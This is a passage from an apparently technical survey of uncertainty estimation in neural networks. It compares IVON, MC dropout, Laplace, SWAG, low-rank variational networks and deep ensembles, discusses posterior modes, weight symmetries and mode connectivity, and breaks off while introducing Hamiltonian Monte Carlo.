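Blundell and colleagues matched dropout on MNIST, but their method and its relatives did poorly on larger networks, partly because the random draws make the gradients noisy. By the early 2020s many researchers doubted that variational inference could work at scale. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024) challenged this view in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* with an optimiser called IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton). It fits the same kind of independent Gaussians but obtains the variances from a quantity it already uses to set its step sizes.

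At each step, IVON draws weights w from the current q, with mean m and standard deviation σ, and computes the gradient g at that point. It then estimates how sharply the loss curves in each weight as

$$\hat{h} = g \cdot \frac{w - m}{\sigma^2}$$

To see why this works, take a loss with its minimum at m and a curvature of 4. At a distance of 0.1 from m, the gradient is 0.4. If σ is also 0.1, the estimate is 0.4 × 0.1/0.01 = 4. Other draws give estimates above or below 4, but their average is right. IVON keeps a running average h of these estimates and a running average ḡ of the gradients, and updates

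$$m \leftarrow m - \alpha\,\frac{\bar{g} + \delta m}{h + \delta}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(h + \delta)}}$$

where α is the learning rate, δ the weight decay and N the number of training examples. With 50,000 examples, a weight with h + δ = 0.01 has a σ of 0.045, and a weight with h + δ = 1 has a σ of 0.0045. A single estimate can be negative, so the update of h includes a correction that keeps it positive.

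These updates closely resemble those of Adam, a standard optimiser that also scales its steps by a running average. *Information Geometry of Variational Bayes* (2025) compares the two algorithms line by line and attributes the small difference in their running times to IVON's random draws. Shen and colleagues used IVON to train a GPT-2 language model with 773 million weights from scratch. It reached a perplexity (the exponential of the average NLL per token) of 12.6, against 13.0 with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained with IVON reached 77.5% accuracy and an ECE of 0.022. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) reached 76.6% and 0.038, and AdamW, a weak baseline for this task, reached 75.2% and 0.066.

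Some of these gains come from better training and some from averaging. Shen and colleagues separated the two effects by testing the single network at the mean m as well. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, that network had an NLL of 1.28 and an ECE of 0.152, both worse than with SGD (1.08 and 0.113). Averaging predictions over 64 draws around the same mean lowered them to 0.91 and 0.021. On ImageNet, averaging lowered the NLL only from 0.884 to 0.869. IVON works poorly with batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales activations using their statistics over a batch of examples.

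### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a way to prevent overfitting. Each training step applies a random mask that switches off some units, so the network cannot rely on any one of them. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed keeping the random masks at prediction time and averaging the outputs. This requires no change to training, so it works with any network already trained with dropout.

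In this interpretation, the dropout mask is part of q. Training fits a matrix M for each layer, and a draw from q multiplies each column of M by a random z that is 0 or 1. One pass with a random mask gives a one-draw estimate of the ELBO's first term, and weight decay approximates the penalty. Dropout training, interpreted this way, minimises the divergence from q to the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a model that places a probability distribution directly on functions.

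Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, point out a gap in the mathematics behind this claim. The dropout q puts all its probability on a set of weight values with zero volume. A Gaussian prior gives that set no probability, so the divergence is undefined. Gal and Ghahramani had suggested replacing each exact value with a very narrow Gaussian, and Gal later suggested rounding the weights to a grid. Hron and colleagues prove that, after subtracting an infinite constant, both repairs lead to the same objective, which they call the quasi-KL divergence. Its gradients match those that dropout training already uses, so the algorithm does optimise a well-defined objective. But this objective no longer gives a lower bound on the log evidence, which may explain why practitioners have had to tune the prior on validation data.

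Le Folgoc and colleagues object to where dropout places its probability. If training fits the values (a, b) for two weights and dropout acts on each separately, the only possible draws are (a, b), (a, 0), (0, b) and (0, 0). This q has four peaks even when the posterior has one, and dropout's design fixes their arrangement, whatever the data. In a regression with ten weights, the 1,024 possible draws did not include the function that generated the data, so dropout gave that function zero probability. The dropout rate controls the spread, and the user chooses it, often to maximise accuracy.

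That MC dropout gives the truth zero probability is a weak objection by itself, because a deep ensemble also consists of finitely many points. Where those points lie is a more serious problem. In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) fitted curves to 15, 50 or 150 noisy points with a gap in the middle. A Gaussian process and a Bayesian network fitted by Markov chain sampling both became less certain inside the gap and beyond the ends of the data, but the variance from MC dropout stayed nearly constant across the whole range. Combining dropout networks from several random seeds restored much of the increase in uncertainty, because the seeds disagreed most where data were scarce.

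These were small regression problems, and Djupskås and colleagues say that rejecting the method outright would take more experiments. MC dropout can still improve an image classifier's probabilities, as the CIFAR-10 results below show. It seems best to treat it as a form of averaging that takes little compute, to check the spread of its predictions on each task, and to put little weight on its derivation as a posterior.

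### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation starts from a finished MAP solution w*. The gradient of the training loss L is zero there, so the first informative term in an expansion around w* is the curvature:

$$L(w) \approx L(w^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}(w - w^*)^\top H\,(w - w^*)$$

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L at w*. The posterior density is proportional to exp(−L(w)), and the exponential of a negative quadratic is a Gaussian, so

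$$q(w) = \mathcal{N}(w^*, H^{-1})$$

In the Laplace approximation, a curvature of 25 for a single weight gives a standard deviation of 0.2, and a curvature of 1 gives a standard deviation of 1. MacKay introduced the method to neural networks in the early 1990s. It needs no retraining, so a user can apply it to a downloaded network. Developers still build tools for this, such as the package *laplax* (2025).

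The obstacle is the size of the Hessian H, which has about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ entries for a network with 11 million weights. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) surveys the ways around this. A diagonal approximation keeps only each weight's own curvature. Kronecker factorisation keeps correlations within each layer and stores them as products of two smaller matrices. Most versions also replace the exact Hessian with the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, because the exact Hessian can have negative curvature in some directions and then doesn't define a valid Gaussian.

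The last-layer version fixes every earlier layer at its MAP value and applies the approximation only to the weights that produce the logits. With 512 inputs and 10 classes, the last layer has 5,130 weights including biases. Its full Hessian has about 26 million entries, so an ordinary computer can store and invert it. Daxberger and colleagues make this version the default in their software.

Drawing weights from the Gaussian and averaging the outputs is the most general way to predict, but it can perform poorly with a Gauss–Newton matrix. That matrix describes the curvature of a linearised network, in which the logits change in proportion to the weights, while the draws go through the original nonlinear one. Using the linearised network for prediction too removes the mismatch. The logits then have a Gaussian distribution whose mean is the MAP network's output and whose covariance is

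$$J(x)\, H^{-1} J(x)^\top$$

where J(x) contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights. For two classes, this supplies the s² in the formula that lowered a confidence of 0.88 to 0.78. In the last layer the linearisation is exact, because the logits are already linear in those weights, and J(x) consists of the features that the earlier layers compute for x. An input whose features point in a direction that the training data rarely covered gets a large variance.

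The method captures the posterior's shape only through its curvature at one point, and the last-layer version also omits any uncertainty about the features. If the earlier layers give an unusual photograph the same features as a photograph of a typical cat, both get the same predicted probabilities.

### SWAG: a Gaussian from the path of training

*A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Maddox, Garipov and colleagues, 2019) introduces SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian), which fits a Gaussian to the weights that SGD visits. SWAG continues training from a good solution with a high, constant learning rate, so the weights keep moving around the region instead of settling. It records the weights once per pass through the data, and the mean of these snapshots becomes the centre of q.

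The covariance has two parts. One is the variance of each weight across the snapshots. The other is a low-rank matrix made from the last K snapshots, each stored as a column of a matrix D that holds its deviation from the running mean. A draw combines them as

$$w = \bar{w} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,\Sigma_{\text{diag}}^{1/2}\, z_1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2(K-1)}}\, D\, z_2$$

where w̄ is the mean of the snapshots, Σ_diag holds the separate variances, and z₁ and z₂ are vectors of standard Gaussian noise. The noise in z₁ shifts every weight independently. The K values in z₂ shift all the weights together along directions in which training moved them, which restores some of the correlations that a mean-field Gaussian lacks. In exchange, the user has to store K + 2 vectors as large as the network. If the network uses batch normalisation, the software must also recompute that layer's statistics after every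 draw.

The spread of SGD's iterates may have little to do with the posterior. Earlier theory showed that, under certain conditions, SGD with a constant learning rate samples approximately from the posterior. Maddox and colleagues find that deep networks violate those conditions, and they support SWAG with measurements instead. For a 164-layer network on CIFAR-100, they plotted the posterior density along the main directions of the fitted covariance. Within the basin around the solution, the density was roughly Gaussian and SWAG matched its width well. This evidence covers only a handful of directions out of millions, and the spread also depends on the learning rate. In *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) chose that rate by validation log-likelihood, so the width of q is partly tuned.

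### The approximations on one small network

Shen and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-20, a network small enough for the older variational method to train.

| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network (SGD) | 91.9% | 0.288 | 0.040 |
| Mean-field (Blundell and colleagues) | 91.1% | 0.289 | 0.053 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 91.5% | 0.284 | 0.033 |
| MC dropout | 91.9% | 0.242 | 0.008 |
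| SWAG | 92.5% | 0.230 | 0.024 |
| IVON | 92.7% | 0.219 | 0.008 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 93.6% | 0.198 | 0.014 |

The original mean-field method did no better than a single network, and last-layer Laplace did only slightly better. IVON fits the same family of distributions as the original mean-field method, so the family alone cannot explain that method's poor result. With one training run, IVON achieved about three quarters of the ensemble's reduction in NLL. The ensemble had the highest accuracy and the lowest NLL, but IVON and MC dropout had a lower ECE. IVON's developers ran the comparison, and its results may not carry over to larger networks.

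### Low-rank variational networks

IVON makes variational inference cheap to train, but it still stores a mean and a variance for every weight. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, reduce the number of values instead. They write each m × n weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices,

$$W = AB^\top, \qquad A \in \mathbb{R}^{m \times r},\; B \in \mathbb{R}^{n \times r}$$

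and give every entry of A and B an independent Gaussian. To draw a network, the software draws A and B and multiplies them. Training maximises an ELBO with separate penalties for A and B, using the reparameterised gradient of Blundell and colleagues.

A full mean-field layer needs 2mn values, while the low-rank version needs 2r(m + n). The largest matrix in the text classifier turns 30,522 possible tokens into vectors of length 256. Mean-field inference would need 15.6 million values for it, while the low-rank version with r = 16 needs just under 1 million. In the low-rank version, the entries of W are no longer independent, because changing one entry of A shifts a whole row of W and changing one entry of B shifts a whole column.

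Every draw has rank at most r, and such matrices occupy zero volume in the space of all m × n matrices. A zero-volume set caused a problem for MC dropout, but Toure and Stephens avoid it by placing the prior, like q, on A and B. Both distributions then have ordinary densities over the same variables, so the divergence is well defined. The restriction still excludes any solution that needs a higher rank. They prove that replacing a trained matrix with its best rank-r approximation adds little loss when the discarded singular values are small.

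Their text experiment used a four-layer transformer and SST-2, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative. The unfamiliar inputs were news articles. The last column counts all the values each method stores.

| Method | Accuracy | NLL | AUROC on news | Stored values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.812 | 0.490 | 0.500 | 9.9M |
| Full mean-field | 0.752 | 0.552 | 0.622 | 19.8M |
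| SWAG | 0.808 | 0.556 | 0.613 | 208M |
| Low-rank variational | 0.806 | 0.527 | 0.640 | 1.5M |
| Deep ensemble of five | 0.825 | 0.434 | 0.657 | 49.6M |

The low-rank network beat full mean-field inference on every measure in the table while storing a thirteenth as many values. The deep ensemble did better still on accuracy, NLL and AUROC, but it was 33 times as large as the low-rank network. Its AUROC lead of 0.017 is smaller than the low-rank network's standard deviation of 0.028 across four runs, so it is unclear which is better at detecting news articles. The gap in NLL is much larger than the variation between runs.

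A single ordinary network, however, had a lower NLL than the low-rank one, 0.490 against 0.527, and about the same accuracy, so averaging over this posterior did not improve the predicted probabilities on familiar reviews. The single network's AUROC was 0.500 because Toure and Stephens measured uncertainty by disagreement between draws, which is always zero for one network. The entropy of its prediction might have separated the two kinds of text better than chance.

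Full training took 8.2 minutes for the low-rank network, 23.1 for mean-field inference and 64.7 for the ensemble. The differences were smaller in a controlled benchmark, where each pass through the data took 5.9, 6.5 and 19.0 seconds. Compared with mean-field inference, the low-rank network therefore mainly saves memory.

### What more draws can and cannot correct

If a class probability has a standard deviation of 0.2 across independent draws, the average over S draws has a standard error of 0.2/√S, which is about 0.045 for 20 draws and 0.014 for 200. Halving the error requires four times as many draws, each needing another run through all or part of the network. Shen and colleagues found that more draws kept improving predictions on CIFAR-10, with diminishing returns. For GPT-2, averaging outperformed the single network at the mean only with more than eight draws. Jordahn and colleagues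 used 200 draws for their final tests.

Linearised Laplace with the approximation for two classes needs no sampling at prediction time. Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, also avoids sampling for variational networks by treating the activations of every layer as Gaussian and passing their means and variances through the network in one run. On small embedded processors, this was several orders of magnitude faster than a straightforward implementation of repeated sampling.

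Extra draws and exact formulas can't correct a poor q. Jordahn and colleagues note that most of these methods describe the posterior only around a single mode. Laplace, SWAG and IVON each use a single Gaussian, and MC dropout builds all its draws from one fitted set of weights. Suppose the posterior has two equally probable modes, and the networks around them give a class average probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4. The posterior predictive is then 0.6. A local approximation around the first mode gives about 0.8, and increasing the number of draws from 20 to 200 only brings the estimate closer to 0.8.

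## Why the posterior has many modes and what each method covers

Missing a mode matters only if the networks around it make different predictions from those around the modes already covered. If both modes in the last example had given the class a probability of 0.8, the local approximation would have been right. Neural network posteriors contain modes that compute different functions, but they also contain many that compute exactly the same function with rearranged weights, and missing these duplicates does not change the posterior predictive.

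### Copies of the same function

Take a network with one input x and two hidden units that apply the tanh function. The first unit has an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 3, and the second has weights of 2 and −1, so the output is

$$f(x) = 3\tanh(x) - \tanh(2x)$$

Swapping the two units along with their weights only changes the order of the sum. Flipping the signs of both weights of a unit changes nothing either, because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x). Two orders and four combinations of signs make eight settings of the weights with the same output for every input. For a layer of H tanh units, the number of equivalent settings is

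$$H! \times 2^H$$

which is about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ for H = 16. All these settings have the same likelihood. A Gaussian prior with mean zero and equal variances also gives them the same prior density, so each mode of the posterior has a copy at every one of them. Wiese, Wimmer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry*, count about 2.6 × 10⁵⁴ equivalent settings for three such layers. For a ResNet-50, reordering alone gives 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹, according to Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*.

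These numbers look hopeless for Monte Carlo integration, but the copies do no harm to the average. Wiese and colleagues divide the weight space into E regions, where E is the number of equivalent settings, so that each region contains one copy of every function. The posterior and the predictions repeat exactly from region to region, so

$$\int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw = E \int_{S_1} p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

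where S₁ is any one of the regions. (The equation ignores a negligible set of points on the boundaries.) Each region holds 1/E of the posterior probability, and the factor E cancels this. A sampler therefore needs to cover only one region's worth of functions, and its draws can lie in any mixture of regions.

Networks with ReLU units, which output max(0, x), also have a continuous symmetry. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant leaves the function unchanged, but it can change the prior density. Incoming and outgoing weights of 4 and 1 have the same product as 2 and 2, but their squares sum to 17 rather than 8, so weight decay favours the balanced pair. Training doesn't fully balance the weights, however. Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023), in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, computed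 the rescaling that minimises the sum of squared weights for small networks trained with weight decay, and none of the networks had reached it.

Networks also have more redundancy than their exact symmetries account for. In *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) studied networks whose designers had removed the permutation symmetry, for example by fixing some weights at random constants. Units could often still take over each other's roles on the inputs the network receives. For instance, a unit with no connection to one pixel can recover that pixel's brightness from correlated pixels nearby.

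### Modes that make different predictions

A posterior over a single weight is enough to show what each method captures. Suppose it has probability 0.7 in a Gaussian peak around w = −2 and 0.3 in another around w = +2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The network gives class 1 a probability of sigmoid(w). The average of this probability is 0.129 over the left peak and 0.871 over the right one, so the posterior predictive is

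$$0.7 \times 0.129 + 0.3 \times 0.871 = 0.352$$

A local approximation around the larger mode gives 0.129. In an ensemble with one member at each mode, the members' predictions are 0.119 and 0.881. Weighting them by 0.7 and 0.3 gives an average of 0.348, which is almost exact. A deep ensemble weights them equally, which gives 0.500. Critics of the Bayesian interpretation of ensembles emphasise this error.

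Now let the probability be sigmoid(−|w|), so that the sign of w no longer matters and both peaks compute the same function.

| Method | Peaks compute different functions | Peaks compute the same function |
|---|---|---|
| Exact average | 0.352 | 0.129 |
| Average over the larger peak only | 0.129 | 0.129 |
| One point per peak, weights 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.348 | 0.119 |
| One point per peak, equal weights | 0.500 | 0.119 |

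When the peaks represent identical functions, the local approximation is exact and the ensemble contains the same network twice. The ensemble's remaining error comes from ignoring the width of the peak. That error is only 0.01 here because the peaks are narrow, but it can be much larger with wider peaks. In the earlier example, averaging lowered a confidence of 0.88 to 0.78. Adding more copies of the same peak would not reduce this error.

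Real posteriors can resemble either column. Wiese and colleagues sampled the posteriors of networks with three hidden tanh units on two artificial regression problems, then mapped all the samples into a single region. This left one mode on one dataset and three on the other, where each mode fit a different curve to the data. A Laplace approximation around one of those three modes would have missed the other two curves.

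Finding every mode from random starts can take many attempts. In one example from the paper, independent sampling runs reach three modes with probabilities of 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. By a general bound, 1,274 runs are enough to find all three with a probability of at least 0.99. The bound is loose. In this example 56 runs are enough, because the chance that they all miss the rarest mode is 0.92⁵⁶, or about 0.009. If training runs reached the modes at these rates, a deep ensemble of five would miss the rarest one 66% of the time.

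### Predictions from separate runs and around one run

Whether an ensemble or a local approximation captures more depends on how much predictions vary between modes and within them. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, measured both. They trained several convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, from a small one with 64% accuracy to a ResNet-20 with 90%, and ran some of the tests on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet too. Around a single trained solution, they generated further networks in four ways:

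- moving the weights in random directions
- applying random dropout masks
- sampling from a Gaussian with a separate variance for each weight, fitted to the last steps of training
- sampling from a low-rank Gaussian fitted to the same steps

They compared these with networks trained from new random starts.

The weight vectors of two separately trained networks were almost orthogonal. This alone doesn't show that the networks predict differently, since a network and a copy with shuffled units can also have distant weights yet make the same predictions. The share of test images that two networks classify differently is more informative. Fort and colleagues divided this share by the error rate of the sampled network because inaccurate networks disagree more.

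They also calculated how often two networks would disagree if their errors were independent. If each is 90% accurate on ten classes, exactly one is right on 18% of images and both are wrong in different ways on another 0.9%, so they disagree on 18.9%. Separately trained networks disagreed less than this, but they combined accuracy and disagreement better than any of the networks sampled around one solution. The sampled networks lost more accuracy the further their predictions moved from the original ones. The gap between the separately trained and sampled networks was wider for harder datasets and stronger networks.

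The difference was also large on unfamiliar inputs. Fort and colleagues tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 on photographs of house numbers from SVHN. They drew five networks by each method and used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much the five networks' predictions differed. Like the epistemic term, this divergence compares each network's probabilities with the group's average.

| Source of the five networks | Divergence on SVHN |
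|---|---|
| Separate training runs | 0.384 |
| Random directions around one solution | 0.155 |
| Different points along one training run | 0.153 |
| Low-rank Gaussian | 0.087 |
| Gaussian with separate variances | 0.034 |

Separate runs disagreed about 2.5 times as much as the most varied networks from a single run, and 11 times as much as samples from the simplest Gaussian. This is strong evidence that the local methods in the experiment missed functions that training from new random starts reaches. It is weaker evidence against local approximations in general, because the two Gaussians describe the spread of recent training steps and may be much narrower than the mode. Predictions that disagree more are also not necessarily closer to the posterior predictive, and testing whether they are requires samples from the posterior.

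One training run can visit several modes if the learning rate repeatedly rises, so that the network leaves one solution, and then falls, so that it settles in another. Fort and colleagues tested a sampler of this type with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Each run had three cycles of 50 passes over the data. Networks from different cycles of the same run were still less diverse than networks from separate starts.

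Because there are so many copies, several ensemble members could in principle compute the same function. Laurent and colleagues found no sign of this among 1,000 ResNet-18 networks trained separately on CIFAR-100, and the disagreement between pairs varied very little. This result doesn't hold for every architecture, since the graph networks of Vieira and colleagues, described earlier, ended up with different weights but nearly identical functions. Laurent and colleagues also found no significant correlation between a pair's disagreement on CIFAR-100 and its disagreement on SVHN, so diversity on familiar data may be a poor guide to diversity on unfamiliar inputs.

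The same paper tries to measure how close each method comes to the posterior using the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two sets of samples that is zero when their distributions match. For a Laplace approximation on CIFAR-100, the distance was 5.7 around one solution and 0.6 around ten. After the researchers removed the symmetries from the weights, the distances were 7.0 and 4.3, so much of the apparent gain from using ten solutions seems to come from covering more symmetric copies. A deep ensemble scored 0.0 both before and after the symmetries were removed, but it matches the reference "posterior" by construction, because that reference was itself a collection of 1,000 separately trained networks. The scores therefore measure how well each method reproduces the results of repeated training, which may differ from the true posterior.

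### Paths between solutions

The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* describes ensemble members as distinct modes with high-loss barriers between them. That description fits the straight line between two solutions. Researchers define the barrier between weights w_A and w_B as the highest loss on that line minus the average loss at its ends:

$$\max_{0 \le \lambda \le 1} L\bigl((1-\lambda) w_A + \lambda w_B\bigr) - \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(L(w_A) + L(w_B)\bigr)$$

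Symmetry alone can create a barrier. In the two-unit network above, the first unit has incoming weight 1 and outgoing weight 3, or (1, 3), and the second has (2, −1). Swapping the units gives a copy with (2, −1) and (1, 3) that computes the same function. Halfway between the two copies, both units have weights (1.5, 1), so the output is 2 tanh(1.5x). At x = 0.5 this is 1.27, while both copies output 0.62. The straight line between the copies therefore passes through weights that compute a different function, which may fit the data badly.

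Curved paths usually avoid the barrier. In 2018, groups led by Garipov and Draxler each found continuous paths of low loss between separately trained solutions, a property known as mode connectivity. Fort and colleagues built such a path by taking points on the straight line and training each one until it reached a region of low loss. Accuracy stayed nearly constant along the path, but predictions on individual images changed, so the two ends computed different functions. The posterior is therefore better pictured as a long ridge with many functions along it than as a set of isolated peaks.

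Ainsworth and colleagues asked whether reordering the units could remove the barrier on the straight line as well. They looked for the order of network B's units that brings its weights closest to network A's. For a network with more than two weight layers, finding the best order is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known. Their algorithm therefore reorders one layer at a time while holding the others fixed, and repeats this until the match stops improving, which takes seconds to minutes. Reordering doesn't change the function that network B computes, but it often makes the barrier to network A much lower. The barrier fell to zero on MNIST and, for very wide ResNets, on CIFAR-10.

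These results support a conjecture by Entezari and colleagues from 2021 that, after suitable reordering, most solutions found by SGD lie in a single basin, a connected region of low loss with no barriers on straight lines. The evidence has clear limits:

- Networks of ordinary width on CIFAR-10 kept their barriers. A ResNet-20 had to be about 32 times as wide as usual before the barrier disappeared.
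- On ImageNet, reordering reduced the barrier by 67% but did not remove it.
- The effect appears only gradually during training.
- Ainsworth and colleagues constructed solutions that no reordering can connect. SGD did not produce these solutions, so they do not contradict the conjecture, but they show that the architecture alone does not guarantee a single basin.

A failed search doesn't refute the conjecture either, since a better order may exist among the astronomical number of possibilities.

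Connecting pairs of networks is also easier than connecting a whole ensemble. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) separates a weak form of linear connectivity, in which each pair of networks may need its own reordering, from stronger forms. A single basin requires one consistent reordering for all the networks. The original algorithm for merging more than two networks aligns each network with the average of the others, but *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that this average may not lie in any basin, and merges the networks in pairs instead.

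*Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) shows exactly how reordering hidden units affects the connections between solutions in linear networks with square, invertible weight matrices. Any two perfect solutions of a two-layer network differ by an invertible matrix, whose determinant is either positive or negative. The determinant cannot change sign along a continuous path of invertible matrices, because it would have to pass through zero. The solutions therefore form two disconnected sets, and swapping two hidden units moves a solution from one set to the other by reversing the sign. The paper proves that all perfect solutions are connected once reordering is allowed. No equally complete result exists for networks with nonlinear units.

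Networks in the same loss basin can still compute different functions. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) averaged the weights of separately trained networks without reordering their units. As the networks got wider, the averaged network's accuracy approached that of the originals, and temperature scaling brought the loss barrier close to zero. For ResNet-20 networks at 32 times the usual width on CIFAR-10, the remaining loss barrier was 0.087 without reordering and 0.173 with it. Randomly shuffling the units before averaging did little harm, so the networks had not simply happened to learn the same features in the same places.

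Ito and colleagues explain this by comparing the outputs of the layers. In a sufficiently wide network, layer ℓ of the averaged network outputs approximately

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{\ell}\bigl(f_\ell^{A}(x) + f_\ell^{B}(x)\bigr)$$

where the two terms are the outputs of the same layer in networks A and B. In the last layer, these outputs are the logits. The averaged network therefore predicts the same classes as an ensemble that averages the logits of A and B. Its logits are too small, by a factor of 2^(ℓ−1), and this is what temperature scaling corrects. The low-loss line between A and B thus passes through a mixture of their two functions. The effect depended on strong enough weight decay, and the experiments used only small datasets such as MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

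Mode connectivity weakens the claim that ensembles help because their members sit on separate peaks. Members help because their predictions differ, and predictions can also differ within one connected region. In principle, a broad enough approximation around one solution could cover the functions that several training runs find, but the Gaussians in Fort and colleagues' experiments covered much less.

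### How extra units change the posterior

Most of this evidence comes from optimisation, which finds points of low loss but does not measure how much posterior probability surrounds them. Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, drew samples from the posterior instead. They studied overparametrised networks, which have more hidden units than they need to represent the data, and found their posteriors much less fragmented than those of small networks.

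An extra unit can turn an isolated solution into a continuous set of solutions. For example, a ReLU unit with incoming and outgoing weights of 2 contributes 4 ReLU(x) to the output, and its squared weights sum to 8. A larger network can split it into two units with weights (1, 1) and (√3, √3). Together they contribute (1 + 3) ReLU(x) = 4 ReLU(x), and their squared weights still sum to 2 + 6 = 8. Any other division of the 4 works too. All these settings have the same likelihood and the same Gaussian prior density, so they form a surface of equal posterior density. With more spare units, the surface has more dimensions.

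Kobialka and colleagues show that individual weights then come to resemble draws from the prior. In their simplest case, a linear network computes βx through M hidden units, and the data fix only the sum of the M products of incoming and outgoing weights. With one unit, the product must equal β, but with M units the products need only average β/M, which is 0.01 for β = 1 and M = 100. Each weight can therefore vary almost as freely as the prior allows while the sum still fits the data.

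The Laplace approximation gives a similar result for more complex networks. Its covariance is the inverse of the curvature, which is the sum of a data term and a prior term. In a direction that does not affect the network's outputs on the training data, the data term is zero. A Gaussian prior with variance σ² contributes 1/σ², so the posterior variance equals the prior variance, σ². Extra units add many such directions.

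The experiments agree with this account in the networks' middle layers. Kobialka and colleagues ran up to 10,000 independent chains per dataset, each a sequence of draws from its own random start, and plotted the distribution of one or two weights at a time. In small networks, the chains stayed in separate clusters. In larger ones, the distributions from different chains overlapped far more, and combined they looked like a smooth hump around zero, similar to the prior. The sampled functions also became more varied, but the paper does not establish whether this was due to the smoother posterior or the larger number of weights.

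Larger networks may also be easier to sample because chains get stuck less often. A ReLU unit outputs zero when its input is negative, and if every unit does so, the chain has no gradient to follow. In the paper's simplest ReLU network, where the network's inputs are positive and the first-layer weights are distributed symmetrically around zero, this happens with probability 2^(−M) for M units. That is one in four for two units and about one in 65,000 for 16.

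A posterior can have thousands of separate peaks even if the histogram of one weight is smooth. The peaks can blend into a single hump when a plot shows only one or two weights out of hundreds, and reordering the units makes this likely. Overlap between individual chains is better evidence that the whole posterior is smooth, but it too concerns only a few weights at a time. Similarly, a network may have learned from the data even if its weight histograms resemble the prior. Kobialka and colleagues found a complex pattern of correlations between weights, and they attribute the resemblance mainly to looking at weights separately.

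Another way to judge fragmentation is to track the test log-likelihood as more chains join the average. It should keep rising if every chain finds an important new group of functions. In fully connected networks on tabular data and a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, it levelled off after about 10 to 20 chains, then rose only slowly, up to 10,000 chains in the longest experiment. Kobialka and colleagues take this as a sign that a practical number of chains can approximate the posterior well.

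The levelling-off is better evidence of how many chains a user needs than of how many modes exist. An average over randomly chosen, entirely separate modes would also level off, because each further draw reduces the random error by less. The ImageNet ensembles of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues gained little beyond five members, even though separately trained ImageNet networks make clearly different predictions.

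Describing the posterior as a set of isolated peaks thus seems fair for small networks but misleading for the middle layers of overparametrised ones. In the larger networks, weights in the first and last layers still had several peaks or very narrow distributions. Kobialka and colleagues suggest that biases, the constants added to each unit's input, disrupt the symmetry there. Their theory mainly covers fully connected ReLU networks close to solutions with the smallest possible weights, and assumes a fixed assignment of the extra units to the functions they share. The networks were also small. Most of the fully connected ones had three or four hidden layers of 16 units, and a ResNet used for CIFAR-10 had 76,106 weights, compared with about 11 million in a standard ResNet-18.

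## What near-exact sampling shows about both methods

Fort and colleagues had no posterior samples, so they could not tell whether separately trained networks or networks sampled around one solution come closer to the posterior predictive. In 2021, Izmailov and colleagues used an enormous amount of computation to sample the posterior of a 20-layer image classifier. They then measured how far the predictions of methods that need less computation, including deep ensembles, were from the predictions given by those samples.

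### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws sets of weights one after another, with each draw starting from the last. If the chain runs long enough, it visits each region of weight space in proportion to that region's posterior probability. The rule for moving uses only the ratio of two posterior densities, so the unknown constant p(D) cancels.

Simple versions propose random steps, and in a space with this many dimensions almost every random step leads to worse weights. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) uses the gradient to avoid this. It treats the weights as the position of a particle that slides without friction over a landscape whose valleys are regions of high posterior density. Write f(w) for log p(D|w) + log p(w). One iteration has three steps:

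1. Draw a random momentum m, with one standard Gaussian value for each weight.
2. Simulate the particle's motion in many small "leapfrog" steps of size Δ. Each one updates the momentum by half a step, the weights by a full step and the momentum by another half:

$$m \leftarrow m + \tfrac{\Delta}{2}\nabla f(w), \qquad w \leftarrow w + \Delta m, \qquad m \leftarrow m + \tfrac{\Delta}{2}\nabla f(w)$$

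3. Accept the end point (w′, m′) with the probability below. Otherwise, stay at the old weights and count them again.

$$\min\left\{1,\ \exp\left(f(w') - f(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert m\rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert m'\rVert^2\right)\right\}$$

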